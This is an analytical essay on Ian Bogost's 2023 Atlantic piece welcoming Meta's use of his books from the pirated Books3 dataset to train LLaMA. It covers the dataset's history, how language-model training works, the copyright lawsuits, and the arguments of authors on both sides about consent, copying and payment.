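# Ian Bogost's Essay "My Books Were Used to Train Meta's Generative AI. Good."

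## How Bogost's books came to train Meta's model

The American writer and game designer Ian Bogost published the essay "My Books Were Used to Train Meta's Generative AI. Good." in *The Atlantic* in late September 2023. The magazine had recently released an online tool for searching Books3, a data set of about 191,000 ebooks, mostly pirated. Meta, the company behind Facebook, had used Books3 to help build its language model LLaMA. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. Bogost learned that Books3 included some of his work. Many writers in the same position protested, but Bogost argued that anyone who publishes has to expect uses they never approved.

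*About Me*, the biography on Bogost's website, lists several careers. He is a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, with posts in film and media studies, computer science and design, and previously spent almost 20 years at Georgia Tech. His doctorate is in comparative literature. Since 2013 he has written for *The Atlantic*, the magazine that exposed the contents of Books3. He runs a small game studio and made Cow Clicker, a Facebook game that mocked Facebook games. His 11 books include academic studies, such as *Persuasive Games* and *Alien Phenomenology*, and *Play Anything*, which is for general readers. Besides writing books, he has worked in publishing. He co-founded a company in the early 2000s that sold educational books, and he co-edits two book series.

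### From ebook to training data

Most ebooks are ePub files, which bundle the text with formatting, images and a table of contents. Training requires only the text, so whoever prepares the data first converts each file to plain text. In the data set that Meta used, each book became one very long line with the label "text" in front of it. The title, author and publisher were kept only where they appeared in the text itself, such as on the copyright page.

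Software then splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's model, describes using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces.

Training repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that the author in fact wrote and computes a penalty:

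$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, very slightly to lower the penalty. LLaMA came in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Each adjustment used a batch of 4 million tokens, more than twenty times the length of an ordinary book.

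At the end of training, Meta has a long list of adjusted numbers. The model has no stored books to consult, but some passages can affect the numbers so strongly that the model will reproduce them. How often that happens became an important question later.

### Books3 and the Pile

In July 2020, OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Shawn Presser, an independent developer who was then out of work, set out with a few fellow enthusiasts to recreate it. They needed books because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 partly on two collections that it called Books1 and Books2. OpenAI had disclosed very little about either, but Presser suspected that one of them came from a shadow library, an online collection that distributes books without the rights holders' permission.

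Wired's *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* (2023) describes what he did next. While looking for a way to download Library Genesis, a large shadow library, he found The Eye, a group of data archivists whose site linked to books from another shadow library, Bibliotik. He converted the files with a script by the late open-access activist Aaron Swartz and ended up with around 196,000 books. The job took a week. He named the result Books3, after OpenAI's Books1 and Books2, and The Eye put it online in October 2020.

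Presser's stated reason was competition. He wanted independent developers to have "OpenAI-grade training data", and he told the journalist Alex Reisner that without Books3 only OpenAI could do what it was doing. In *Revealed*, the first of his *Atlantic* articles on the subject, Reisner (2023) reports that Presser sympathised with authors but was more afraid of a monopoly by wealthy corporations. Bogost relied on this account in his essay. Presser's account seems sincere, and independent developers did get their data. But Meta and the financial company Bloomberg, which were not the kind of developers he wanted to help, also trained models on Books3.

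Some of Presser's collaborators went on to found EleutherAI, a non-profit research collective, which combined Books3 with 21 other sources to make a data set called the Pile. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a paper Presser co-wrote, describes a collection of 825 gibibytes of text (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Books3 supplied 101 of them, and only a sample of web pages was larger. The researchers wanted books because they are long, whereas web pages alone offer few examples of an argument or a plot that holds together over hundreds of pages. They valued Books3 enough to give it extra weight, so one full pass over the Pile goes through Books3 one and a half times.

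Gao and colleagues disclosed the lack of permission in a table showing, for each source, whether the data was public, whether its use complied with the host's terms of service, and whether the authors had consented. They counted unknown consent as refusal. Books3 has a tick only for "public". They also wrote that the site hosting the books did not have the owners' permission to post them. They thought US law did not generally require an author's permission for training, but acknowledged that many people consider asking a moral duty. Their legal defence relied partly on the use being non-commercial, an argument that is easier for a volunteer collective to make than for a company the size of Meta.

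A year later, *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) documented the collection source by source. It confirms that the Pile contains all 196,640 documents in Books3, and notes that some details of how Presser gathered and processed the books are not public. It lists checking for copyright violations among the possible further uses of Books3.

Reisner found that about a third of the titles he could identify in the dataset were fiction and two-thirds non-fiction, most of them from the past 20 years. More than 30,000 came from Penguin Random House and its imprints, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 1,800 from Oxford University Press. The dataset included 33 books by Margaret Atwood, nine by bell hooks, 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard and 90 books by one creationist pastor. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) describes it as a mix of works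 in and out of copyright.

### What LLaMA took from it

Meta's researchers decided to train LLaMA only on publicly available data so that others could build on the work. They included "the Books3 section of ThePile" on that basis and named it in their paper. "Publicly available" here means that anyone could download the file, whether or not the writers had agreed to the use of their books.

Touvron and colleagues drew 82% of the model's training text from two large collections of web pages, and most of the rest from computer code, Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Only 4.5% came from Books3 and Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The researchers trained the model on most of the text about once, but on the books a little more than twice.

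By these figures, about 63 billion of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the larger LLaMA models came from books. The average Books3 file is 538 kibibytes, perhaps 90,000 words. Training used each book a little more than twice, so a book of that length would have supplied roughly 400,000 tokens, or about one in every 3.5 million. Removing any single book from the set would almost certainly have made no measurable difference.

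Removing all the books would probably matter more than removing one. The largest LLaMA model did slightly worse than two rival models on a broad test of academic knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suggested this may have been because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the makers of the rival models had used up to 2 terabytes of books. So Meta's own researchers thought that training on a large number of books made a model better. In the quarrel that followed, an author could point to the value of the books as a whole, while a company could answer that each one contributed very little.

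Books3 alone takes up 101 gibibytes in the Pile, yet Touvron and colleagues list only 85 gigabytes of books, including Gutenberg. The only filter they describe for books removed any that overlapped by more than 90% with another. That would remove duplicate editions but keep one copy of each work, and it may or may not account for the whole gap. A title's presence in Books3 is therefore very good evidence, though not quite proof, that LLaMA trained on it.

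Meta disclosed less about its training data afterwards. Reisner noticed that its paper on the second version of the model, released in July 2023, mentioned neither the Pile nor Books3, and Bogost wrote that the next generation "may or may not" still include the set. That generation was also trained on Books3. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats it as public knowledge that Meta trained the first three generations of LLaMA on Books3, citing sources including the record of a lawsuit against the company.

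### The events of 2023

That lawsuit came before the press coverage, in July 2023, when the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement over the use of their books and brought a similar case against OpenAI. (Two years later Chhabria (2025), the federal judge in the Meta case, ruled for the company on fair use.) Within days of the lawsuits, as Schaub recounted in *Kirkus Reviews*, thousands of writers had signed an open letter demanding that AI companies ask permission. Most of them could still only guess whether their own books had been used.

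Reisner's article of 19 August changed that. Reisner, a writer and programmer, had obtained the Pile, which was too large to open in an ordinary text editor. He wrote one program to extract the lines that belonged to Books3, another to find the ISBN (the number that identifies an edition of a book) in each line, and a third to look up those numbers in an online database. Meta declined to comment on its use of Books3. A Bloomberg spokesperson confirmed that the company had used Books3 and said it would leave the set out of future versions of its model.

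Around the same time, a small Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, went through Books3 by hand and found at least 150 works by authors it represented. It sent takedown notices, and The Eye and another host removed their copies. This made Books3 harder to find but did not affect models that companies had already trained.

On 25 September, according to The Walrus, *The Atlantic* published Reisner's "These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech", with a tool that let any author search the set by name and see a list of titles. Bogost wrote his essay on or about 26 September. *Publishing A Book Means No Longer Having Control Over How Others Feel*, technology writer Mike Masnick's defense of the essay in Above the Law, reprints long passages of it and quotes Bogost describing his "day-old knowledge" that his writing was in the set. The essay was one of several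 responses by authors in the magazine. The reading list in Lit Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy* includes it with pieces by Stephen King and Margaret Atwood.

Accounts of the affair give different sizes for Books3, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 196,640 | Biderman and colleagues | Text files in the data set |
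| About 190,000 | Reisner, August 2023 | Entries his programs found |
| More than 170,000 | Reisner, August 2023 | Entries he could match to a book |
| 191,000 | Reisner, September 2023, quoted by Ravitch | Titles he had identified by then |
| 183,000 | Reisner, September 2023, quoted by Ravitch | Titles with a known author, and so open to search |

In August about 20,000 entries either had no ISBN or had one that the database did not recognise. By September Reisner had identified many more. The historian of education Diane Ravitch, who found two of her books in the set, quoted his new totals on her blog. The number of separate works is probably somewhat lower than any of these figures, because a reissue with a new ISBN counts as another title. The remaining difference of about 5,000 between his total and EleutherAI's is harder to explain, though his programs may have failed to process some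 of those files.

The search tool covered only the 183,000 titles with a known author, so a writer who found nothing could still have a book among the other 8,000 or so. Bogost did find his work, but in the passages that Masnick reprints he refers to "some of my writing" without naming any titles.

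## Bogost's case for accepting the use of his books

Bogost's essay is a columnist's quick response rather than a worked-out theory, and its central claim is more about authorship than AI. He argues that people who publish give up the power to approve what others do with their work, and that an author who accepts this has no good reason to make an exception for Meta.

### Permission and the law

Many protesters complained both that Meta had broken the law and that it had never asked their permission. Bogost leaves infringement to the courts and calls permission "a different matter". He thinks authors should learn to live with not having been asked.

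Whether a use infringes copyright is a separate question from whether the author has reason to feel hurt by it. A hostile reviewer can quote a few lines of a novel without anyone's permission. A poet may be delighted to find a whole poem on a fan's website, although the fan has probably infringed copyright. So a court could rule for or against Meta without settling whether authors had reason to feel hurt.

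Similarly, Reisner told Lit Hub that an author could print a notice forbidding anyone to read the book on the Sabbath, but no judge would enforce it. If judges decide that training AI on books is fair use, he said, authors will be unable to forbid that either.

Permission is not wholly separate from infringement, because infringing copyright means doing something that legally requires the owner's permission, such as printing a new edition or adapting a novel for film, without getting it. Reading does not require permission, and in September 2023 no American court had yet decided whether training a language model is more like reading or more like reprinting. Bogost's distinction between permission and infringement works better as a claim about attitudes: whatever the courts decide, authors should not think the world owes them a say in how it uses their books.

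### A plant and its seed

Bogost accepts the use of his books because he thinks publication separates authors from their work. In the passages that Above the Law reprints, he borrows the word "dissemination" from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida to mean that a work leaves its author as a seed leaves a plant. He gives three examples of readers. A retired person starts a Haruki Murakami novel because a grandchild recommended it. A teenager skims Shakespeare for a class. The person who trims Bogost's mother's trees reads his book on play, presumably *Play Anything*, because his mother suggested it.

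None of these readers asked the author's permission, and each came to the book for reasons the author could not have planned. Bogost thinks this is unavoidable because readers "not only can but must" make sense of a work in their own circumstances. A pupil reading Shakespeare, for example, cannot get his approval first. Writers also learn from other writers without asking them.

Bogost also welcomes unpredictable use of his books. He counts it among the pleasures of authorship, and writes that art exceeds its creator's plans "when successful". That probably explains the "Good" in the title, since he would see a use he never imagined as a sign that the book has done well. It is hard to dispute that such uses are unavoidable, but enjoying them is a matter of temperament, and plenty of writers do not.

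Derrida developed his idea of dissemination in the lecture "Signature Event Context" (1971) and the book *Dissemination* (1972). He observed that a written sentence has to remain readable even when its writer and intended reader are absent or dead. A letter that only one recipient could ever read would hardly count as writing. Anyone can therefore move a sentence from one setting to another, where it may mean something else.

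Derrida distinguished dissemination from ordinary ambiguity. A patient reader can list all the meanings of a pun, but dissemination has no complete list, because words keep being read in new settings and the author's intention cannot limit what they come to mean. The French word, like the English one, contains the Latin for "seed", and Derrida also played on its resemblance to the Greek *sema*, "sign".

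Bogost offers his gloss only as what he takes Derrida's term to mean, and it is fair as far as it goes. It keeps the text's separation from its author and its move into new contexts. But for Derrida even a diary or a shopping list is already separated from its writer, so the separation cannot explain why publishing should oblige an author to let go. Derrida was also describing how meaning works, not telling writers what they may object to. No author controls what a sentence will mean in a new setting, but Bogost needs another premise to conclude that no author should mind what a company does with a file of the whole book. He gets that premise from his own pleasure in unplanned uses.

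Derrida might have enjoyed Bogost's essay, judging by his dispute with the American philosopher John Searle. In 1977 Searle published a hostile reply to Derrida's "Signature Event Context". In his answer, Derrida made fun of the copyright notice on Searle's manuscript and quoted a very large part of the reply. When a publisher collected the exchange as *Limited Inc* (1988), Searle refused permission to reprint his side, so the editor summarized it instead. Derrida clearly found the idea of owning an argument comic. But quoting an opponent to answer him is very different from building a commercial product out of his books.

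Derrida draws on Plato. The longest essay in *Dissemination* is a reading of the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue in which Socrates criticizes writing. Socrates says that written words seem intelligent, but if you question them they only repeat themselves. Once a speech is written down, he says, it circulates everywhere and cannot choose between readers who understand it and those who have no business with it. When someone abuses it, it needs its father, the author, to defend it.

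Socrates then uses the image of seed for the opposite purpose from Bogost's. A sensible farmer, he says, would not sow seed he cared about in a shallow pot, where it comes up in eight days for show. He would choose the right soil and wait. Serious teachers do the same when they talk with a suitable pupil. The authors who objected to Books3 were in something like Socrates' position: they wanted to know where their words were going, and Meta looked to them like a reader with no business there. Bogost's plant lets its seed fall anywhere. He accepts Plato's description of writing and declines to treat it as a complaint. (The reprinted passages mention Derrida but not Plato, so the link to the *Phaedrus* runs through Derrida's book.)

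### Why single out Meta?

Bogost also thinks the anger came from internet culture, which he says recasts permission as a moral right. Authors are now online and can tell readers that they have misunderstood a book. Fans gather to promote the accepted interpretation of a novel, film or album and to crush the "wrong" ones. He thinks the reaction to Books3 reflects the same belief that some interpretations of a work are out of bounds.

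This comparison is the weakest step in the essay. The signatories of the July 2023 open letter demanded that companies ask permission; they weren't complaining that LLaMA had misread anybody. The idea that authors keep some moral authority over published work also predates the internet. Since 1928 the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has given authors a "moral right" to object to distortions that would damage their honour or reputation. The comparison holds better if it concerns authority rather than meaning, because a fan who polices interpretations and a novelist who wants a veto over training both assume that the creator's wishes still count after publication.

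His next argument is stronger because it appeals to consistency. If using a book is wrong simply because nobody asked the author, then the retiree was wrong to open the Murakami novel and the tree trimmer was wrong to start *Play Anything*, since neither of them asked. An author who wants to keep such readers must either drop the complaint that nobody asked or find a relevant difference between their use and Meta's. Bogost therefore concludes that to bemoan this one unexpected use is to undermine all the others.

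Bogost writes that Meta may be an unappealing reader, and that cutting prose into tokens may not be how he would like people to read him. He also notes that the company is worth nearly a trillion dollars. These differences do not change his view, because he does not think it is for him to say what his work is good for or whom it might benefit.

This argument works well against an author who objects only out of surprise or dislike of Meta. It does not show that no difference between the uses could matter, and one obvious candidate is that Meta copied whole books from pirated files, while the tree trimmer only read one. Bogost rests his case on a rhetorical question and then on his statement that, as a writer, he feels bad undermining those other uses. That is a good reason for Bogost not to complain, but a much weaker one for a writer who can complain about Meta and still be pleased about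 the tree trimmer.

### Doorstops, vessels and words

Kevin O'Keefe, who runs the legal blogging company LexBlog, reprints another part of the essay in *When Successful, Art Exceeds Its Creator's Plans*. In this part, Bogost lists what can happen to a book after the publisher ships it. He hopes his books serve as "vessels for ideas", but people also use them to prop doors open, kill insects and raise laptops for video calls. He adds being chopped into tokens and reassembled by "the alien mind of a weird machine" to the list, asking "Why not?"

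Bogost then plays down his own importance. He is an author, but also a man who "put some words in order", as countless others have done. He is right about the scale, since any single book made up a minute part of LLaMA's training text. He closes the passage with the provocation that if authorship is nothing more than vanity, the machines may as well put writers out of their misery. The claim is conditional, so he is not calling authorship worthless. He seems to mean that its worth lies in what books do for other people, and that an author who cares mainly about the dignity of being an author has little left to protect.

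Bogost had been thinking along these lines for more than a decade. When Christopher Schaberg, a fellow author, published a book in December 2011, he compared seeing it for the first time to meeting an object from outer space. Bogost responded in February 2012 that writers make words, not books, and that they send those words to a publisher and sign over the right to turn them into a book. His response appears in Progressive Geographies' *Ian Bogost on Making Books and Writing Books*.

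He repeated the remark in a talk that May. According to the environmental theorist Adrian Ivakhiv's notes, *NT10* (2012), Bogost added that there was a gap between academic writing, which aims at having written something, and authorship, which aims at having produced something worth reading. Ivakhiv was paraphrasing as he listened, but his notes help explain the line about vanity, because in 2012 Bogost already disliked writing done mainly for the writer's standing.

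The remark about words does not always support his case, though. Training uses only a book's text, whereas a doorstop needs only the paper. If writers make words and publishers make books, then Meta took exactly the writers' part. Writers also sign their publishing contracts, usually for money, which is an important difference from Books3.

The phrase "alien mind" can be compared with Bogost's philosophy, although this is an interpretation, as he does not make the comparison in the reprinted passages. In *Alien Phenomenology, or What It's Like to Be a Thing*, Bogost (2012) set out a version of object-oriented ontology, a school of thought which holds that nothing exists more or less than anything else and that humans are not the main subject of philosophy. He told Design Observer's *Secret Lives Of Things* (2012) that all things have something like experience, though not as humans have it,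 and that everything is alien to everything else. His examples included a mountain and a digital camera's sensor.

Bogost has wondered what a mountain is like for a camera sensor, so the question of what a book is like for a language model would not shock him. Read this way, the 2023 essay uses "alien" as he would use it of a toaster, not as a warning. His book also had a chapter's worth of practical advice for philosophers on "carpentry", which means doing philosophy by making things. *Carpentry vs. Art* (2013) describes articles and books as only one example of carpentry. Someone who sees books as one of many kinds of made object is likely to be relaxed about odd uses of them.

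But in the same interview, Bogost said that caring about things for their own sake might stop people from turning everything into a utility for something else, "particularly a convertible financial instrument". Turning 191,000 books into raw material for a product owned by one of the world's richest companies looks very much like what he had in mind. His philosophy makes the idea of a machine reading his books less frightening, but it offers little reassurance about Meta.

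### Theft, innovation or liberation

Bogost's case is also political. He follows Presser in presenting Books3 as resistance to large companies, and adds that Meta described its next model as "free for research and commercial use". He rightly says this claim needs scrutiny. Meta's licence restricted what others could do with its own work. It barred users from using the model's output to improve other language models, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

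Bogost noticed a smaller irony in how people got access to *The Atlantic*'s search tool. Within hours of its release, a writer was circulating a link that let people use it without subscribing, so they could avoid paying for the tool while being outraged that others were getting writers' work for free.

Bogost concludes that theft is "an original sin of the internet", and that people have never settled on a name for it. They call it piracy when someone uploads software to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, or books to Books3. They called it innovation when Google copied and indexed the web without asking, and sometimes they call it liberation. He thinks AI merely repeats this ambiguity. The history is fair, and it explains why one honest person could see Presser's upload as a robbery and another could see it as a public library. But it is a weak defence of Meta. People came to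 accept Google's index partly because it sent readers to the pages it had copied, and nothing guarantees that a language model will do the same for books.

Bogost writes that he is not sure what he makes of all this, either as an author or as "a citizen of the future", and that he has trouble drawing any "novel or definitive conclusions". The headline sounds far more certain, but magazine editors usually write headlines, and the "Good." may not have been his. According to Above the Law, people were shouting at Bogost all over social media, mostly because of the title. He commits himself only to the view that he is not entitled to approve the uses of his books, and he would rather not start trying. He leaves open whether Meta acted lawfully and whether its models will be good for anyone.

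### Others who did not object

Masnick agreed with Bogost and was much more confident. He thought the authors' lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of copyright law, a question on which Bogost took no position. He began with an old worry about giving up copyright, that someone bad might reuse the work, and replied that this can happen to any published work. A reader may misinterpret it absurdly or take it as inspiration for something terrible, and the author can denounce the result but cannot prevent it. Machines might read published work just as people do, he argued, and what they do with it is "not really your call".

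Masnick therefore leaves authors a right to complain, though Bogost seems reluctant to use it. He also welcomes training because sharing more information lets people do more with it. While many news sites were blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies, he hoped that more of those companies would use the articles on his own site, Techdirt. Two authors had told him privately that they agreed but were afraid to say so publicly. That is a small number, but it suggests that the public reaction may have looked a little more unanimous than it was.

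O'Keefe's reasons come from the law. Leaders of large firms told him one January that they planned to sign a letter demanding that OpenAI, Google and others stop collecting the articles that firms publish openly online. He wished them "lots of luck" and asked why lawyers would want to hold back the advancement of the law. By the time he wrote about Bogost, he believed the plan had faded. His case is strong for legal blogs, because firms give those articles away, generally to build a reputation and attract clients, and lose little if a machine spreads the ideas further. A novelist who lives on sales is in a different position. O'Keefe acknowledges that an intellectual property lawyer might disagree with him.

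Stephen King and Margaret Atwood had already responded to the same news in August 2023, each with an essay in *The Atlantic*, as Kirkus Reviews' *Stephen King, Margaret Atwood React to AI Pirating* reports. King said he would not forbid computers to learn from his stories even if he could. He compared trying to do so to King Canute ordering back the tide, and to the Luddites smashing machines in early nineteenth-century England. He also doubted that a machine without sentience could be truly creative, and thought the AI poetry he had seen was like prop money in a film, convincing only at a glance.

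King's reasons have almost nothing to do with Bogost's. His comparison with the tide gives authors no reason to be pleased, since they could agree that resistance is hopeless and still think the training is wrong. King's argument also depends more on events. If a court or a licensing system stopped companies from training on books without permission, the comparison would fail, but Bogost's view of authorship would not be affected.

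Some writers responded to the use of their books without defending a theory. The cultural critic Erik Davis wrote in Burning Shore's *Techgnostic Times* (2023) that a friend had told him Books3 included his book *Techgnosis* and one by his wife, Jennifer Dumpert. He found this "terribly charming", but his feelings about the training itself were more complex.

Bogost does not appear to have written about the subject at length again, though he has kept writing about other aspects of AI. In *Can AI Help Us Connect With the Real World?*, an opinion piece for *Time*, Bogost (2026) argued that AI could help people look away from their screens.

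## The case against Bogost's view

Bogost's essay drew a lot of anger but very little published argument. Above the Law described attacks on social media, and the two named writers who discussed the essay, Masnick and O'Keefe, both sided with him. *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) cites it once, as an example of "distaste, but not concern". That description fits Bogost's remark about being chopped into tokens, but it leaves out his pleasure in unplanned uses.

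The well-known protests were about Books3 rather than Bogost's essay. The novelist Lauren Groff had objected before he wrote it, and he quotes her. Others published objections in the days after the essay without mentioning it. Harley Rustad, a Canadian author who had also found a book of his in the set, collected responses from 20 writers for The Walrus, and none of them mentions Bogost. These complaints still bear on his argument because he challenged authors to explain why Meta's use of a book is worse than any other use they never approved, and several of these writers gave a reason.

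### Reading a book and copying it

Every use on Bogost's list, including using a book as a doorstop, starts after someone has obtained a copy, presumably one that somebody paid for. Books3 required new copies before any model could learn from the words, and everyone who handled the files, from Presser to Meta, copied whole books. An author can object to this copying and still be happy for people to interpret the books however they like.

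The poet George Murray came close to this position in Rustad's collection. He had already discovered that Canadian universities were photocopying his work for course packs without paying, and he called that a violation too. Bogost thinks that complaining about Meta undermines the other unexpected uses of a book, but Murray objects to unpaid copying, whoever does it, so his complaint doesn't apply to the tree trimmer. He considered Meta worse than the universities, partly because a student who likes his poems may buy another of his books.

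The historian Eric Rauchway (2023) made a narrower complaint in *The only thing worse than being assimilated to the Borg*. He found three of his books about the New Deal in Books3. He had not yet decided what he thought about training, but he was annoyed that Meta had used pirated copies when Mark Zuckerberg could surely afford the "possibly dozens of dollars" for real ones. At $20 each, one copy of every title in Books3 would have cost about $4 million, a trivial sum for Meta.

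The $4 million figure also supports Bogost's view. Few novelists would have been satisfied with the royalty on one extra sale, so if $4 million would have been enough to remedy the copying, then copying was not what made most of the protesters angry. The novelist David Bezmozgis admitted as much to Rustad. He wrote that opponents would still "fundamentally" oppose the companies if they had paid licence fees, and that the theft "just makes it gross". Bogost could add that unlawful copying is a question of infringement, which he left to the courts.

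I think this reply works, and Bogost can still answer an author who dislikes the idea of a machine learning from a novel. But the reply leaves him with no answer for an author who asks how Meta got the novel.

Another novelist, Randy Boyagoda, was bothered by what happens after the copying. While writing *Beggar's Feast* he relied on a dictionary of Sri Lankan English. Years later, he found his novel cited in the online edition for the word "talipot", so he had become a source for the dictionary he had used. Training, by comparison, seemed to him like "dead-letter one-way voracity". But most influence runs in one direction, as when a teenager skims Shakespeare.

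### Consent, credit and pay

The Authors Guild (2023), the main professional body for American writers, addressed the open letter of July 2023 to the heads of companies including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Nearly 8,000 authors had signed it by 17 July, when Michigan Public (2023) reported on it. By 29 September, a few days after Bogost's essay, the Guild counted more than 15,000 writers and supporters.

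The signatories wanted companies to get permission to use copyrighted work and to pay writers for past and continuing use. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), they also wanted payment when a model's output draws on their work, even if the output breaks no current law. The Guild therefore agrees with Bogost that what authors are owed is a separate question from what the law forbids, but it gives the opposite answer to that question.

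Its reasons were largely economic. In the text reprinted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), a blog about AI lawsuits, the signatories warned that companies could use their books to flood the market with mediocre machine-written ones. They put the median income of a full-time writer in 2022 at $23,000. In a later statement on academic and news publishing, the Authors Guild said that training on a writer's work without the writer's permission is "grossly unfair and unethical" even where a publisher owns the copyright. This objection would cover many scholars, who often sign their copyright over to a press.

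Britain's Society of Authors relies more on the law. In August 2024 it wrote to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta on behalf of more than 12,000 members (Books+Publishing, *SoA demands AI firms seek consent, provide ‘appropriate remuneration’*, 2024). The Bookseller quotes the Society's statement that its members "do not authorise or otherwise grant permission" for training, and that unlicensed use "amounts to copyright infringement". Anna Ganley, the Society's chief executive, has argued that technology companies should obey Britain's existing copyright law and that no new one is needed. She also wants companies to be open about how their systems work and to label their output. In March 2026 the Society started its own labelling scheme, developed with the Authors Guild. The Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) describes it as a free service that lets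 authors put "Human Authored" on a back cover.

Bogost does not disagree with the Society about infringement. He does disagree with the Guild, but much more about consent than about pay. American law lets anyone record a cover of a released song without asking the songwriter, as long as the songwriter gets a fixed royalty. Similarly, a writer could accept everything Bogost says about permission and still demand payment from Meta. The passages of his essay in circulation do not address this, which seems to me the most useful gap in his argument because it leaves room for a compromise.

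Bogost's examples of doorstops and tree trimmers are also selective. They make asking for permission look absurd, though it is routine for translations and film adaptations. One romance novelist told Gero and colleagues that training might be more like selling the foreign rights to a book, which a publisher has to negotiate in the contract, as it does film rights.

In Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026), the critic Maris Kreizman describes the limits writers face when they borrow from other people's work. When she turned her blog *Slaughterhouse 90210* into a book, her publisher's lawyers ruled out screenshots from television shows, and she spent about $50,000 on licensed photographs. Biographers of singers can rarely quote more than a line or two of a song. Meanwhile, AI companies claim that their use of whole books is fair use. Bogost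 could consistently reply that Kreizman's bill was ridiculous and that writers should have more freedom to borrow too, but so far only AI companies have that freedom.

Bogost has a better answer to part of Damian Barr's *My novel was stolen by a robot* (2023), which appeared in The Independent the day after Bogost's essay. Barr protested that he had not consented and had received neither credit nor money, and said he would have refused if asked. He also feared for his novel *You Will Be Safe Here*, which deals with British concentration camps in the Boer War and present-day conversion therapy. Broken down into data, he wrote, its attack on racism and homophobia could become a "how to" guide. Bogost's comparison with fans who police interpretations does fit this fear, because a bigoted human reader could misuse the novel in the same way, and no author has ever had a veto over that.

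### One company and everybody's writing

Kreizman wrote *How is Meta Getting Its Hands on Advance Digital Galleys* in March 2025, after Reisner had reported that Meta also used the shadow library LibGen. She likes file-sharing when it brings books to people who cannot afford them, but calls it the "ultimate violation" when it enriches a company then worth $1.56 trillion, which could easily have paid for licences. She objects to the outcome of Presser's project rather than to his motives.

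Kreizman also found a case that Bogost's argument cannot reach. She shrugged at seeing her old book in LibGen, since by her account it had sold about 100 copies. But the search also turned up an essay collection that was not due out until July. Bogost thinks authors lose control by publishing, and she had not published yet. (A listing in LibGen does not prove that Meta trained on the file.)

The novelist Robin Sloan (2025), in *Is it okay?*, considered scale more carefully. He began by ruling out each side's favourite argument. Critics of training could not appeal to copyright law, which he considers flawed. Defenders could not say that people also learn from books, because, he argues, speed and scale affect what we should permit, and no person could answer requests from a million people at once, forever.

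Sloan then attributed much of a model's value to its training data. In his view, a model trained only on Shakespeare would be a brittle imitator, and companies need roughly all the writing they can reach, which he called "Everything", to build an impressive one. He guessed that Everything supplies close to 90% of a model's value, with software and chips supplying the rest, though he would accept an estimate of half. He thought older ideas such as fair use gave little guidance about using all of what people have written, because they assume that someone is using only part of it.

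Sloan's verdict depends on what the models are used for. He argues that training is not okay if companies mainly use the models to produce writing that crowds out human writing, because this ruins the shared body of work that the training relied on. But it is okay if the models help to cure diseases, even with great harm to the arts. He put the chance of such scientific benefits between 10% and 50%. He judged image generators "probably not okay" and leading language models "probably okay", since people were using the language models for much more than producing text. He thought programming was the clearest example, because these models had opened it up to new groups of people.

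This is a serious challenge to Bogost, who reasons about one author and that author's books. He asks who he is to say what his work is good for. That is reasonable modesty about *Play Anything*, but it doesn't extend to the whole collection of books. Someone who takes a pebble home from the beach does no harm, but a company that takes the whole beach does, so you can't judge the use of 191,000 books by repeating the argument about one book 191,000 times. Bogost's best reply is that Sloan's question is for the public to answer, because everyone has a stake in what AI does to science and culture, and authors don't get a special veto because some of the words were theirs. Sloan might well agree, since he never proposes a veto.

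### Who can afford not to mind

For some of the writers in Rustad's collection, the issue was money. Elisabeth de Mariaffi wrote that books and writing pay her mortgage, her children's tuition and her grocery bill, and that seeing corporations use her work for profit was "frankly terrifying". Margaret Atwood had raised a similar fear in August 2023, when, according to Kirkus Reviews, she compared the companies' plans for her to *The Stepford Wives*, in which men replace their wives with robot replicas.

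Bogost has a university post, so he probably depends less on royalties than de Mariaffi does. That may explain his calm, but it doesn't make him wrong. Not all academics are as calm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Meta pirated at least 101 of my books and articles* that Meta had used all of these works without his permission.

The fear of replacement has a more basic problem as an argument about permission, because writers could be replaced even if companies had to ask. A novelist whose books were never in Books3 faces the same competition from machine-written novels as one whose books were. If every author in the set had refused, a company could still have trained a model on older books and whatever it could license, and that model might have competed with them. Permission would protect incomes only if enough writers withheld it to make the models noticeably worse, or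 if writers could charge a good price for it.

### Writers who fit neither side

Only one of Rustad's 20 writers, the poet Christian Bök, was simply pleased. He felt honoured that *Eunoia* was helping to train machines which, like children, "do not need our permission to become literate". Boyagoda's first two reactions were "I made it!" and "Money?", but he settled on disapproval.

In Burning Shore, Erik Davis admitted that he had downloaded huge collections of pirated texts, on subjects from Buddhism to stage magic, because he believed the open library should win out over private ownership. He therefore felt he could not decently join the authors who were suing, and described himself as "more ironically resigned than aggrieved". He still saw a "huge distinction" between filling his own hard drives and what Meta had done. Davis was about as calm as Bogost but did not share his optimism. He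 was putting his old magazine pieces online at the time, and suspected they would mainly serve as a sliver of training data for some company.

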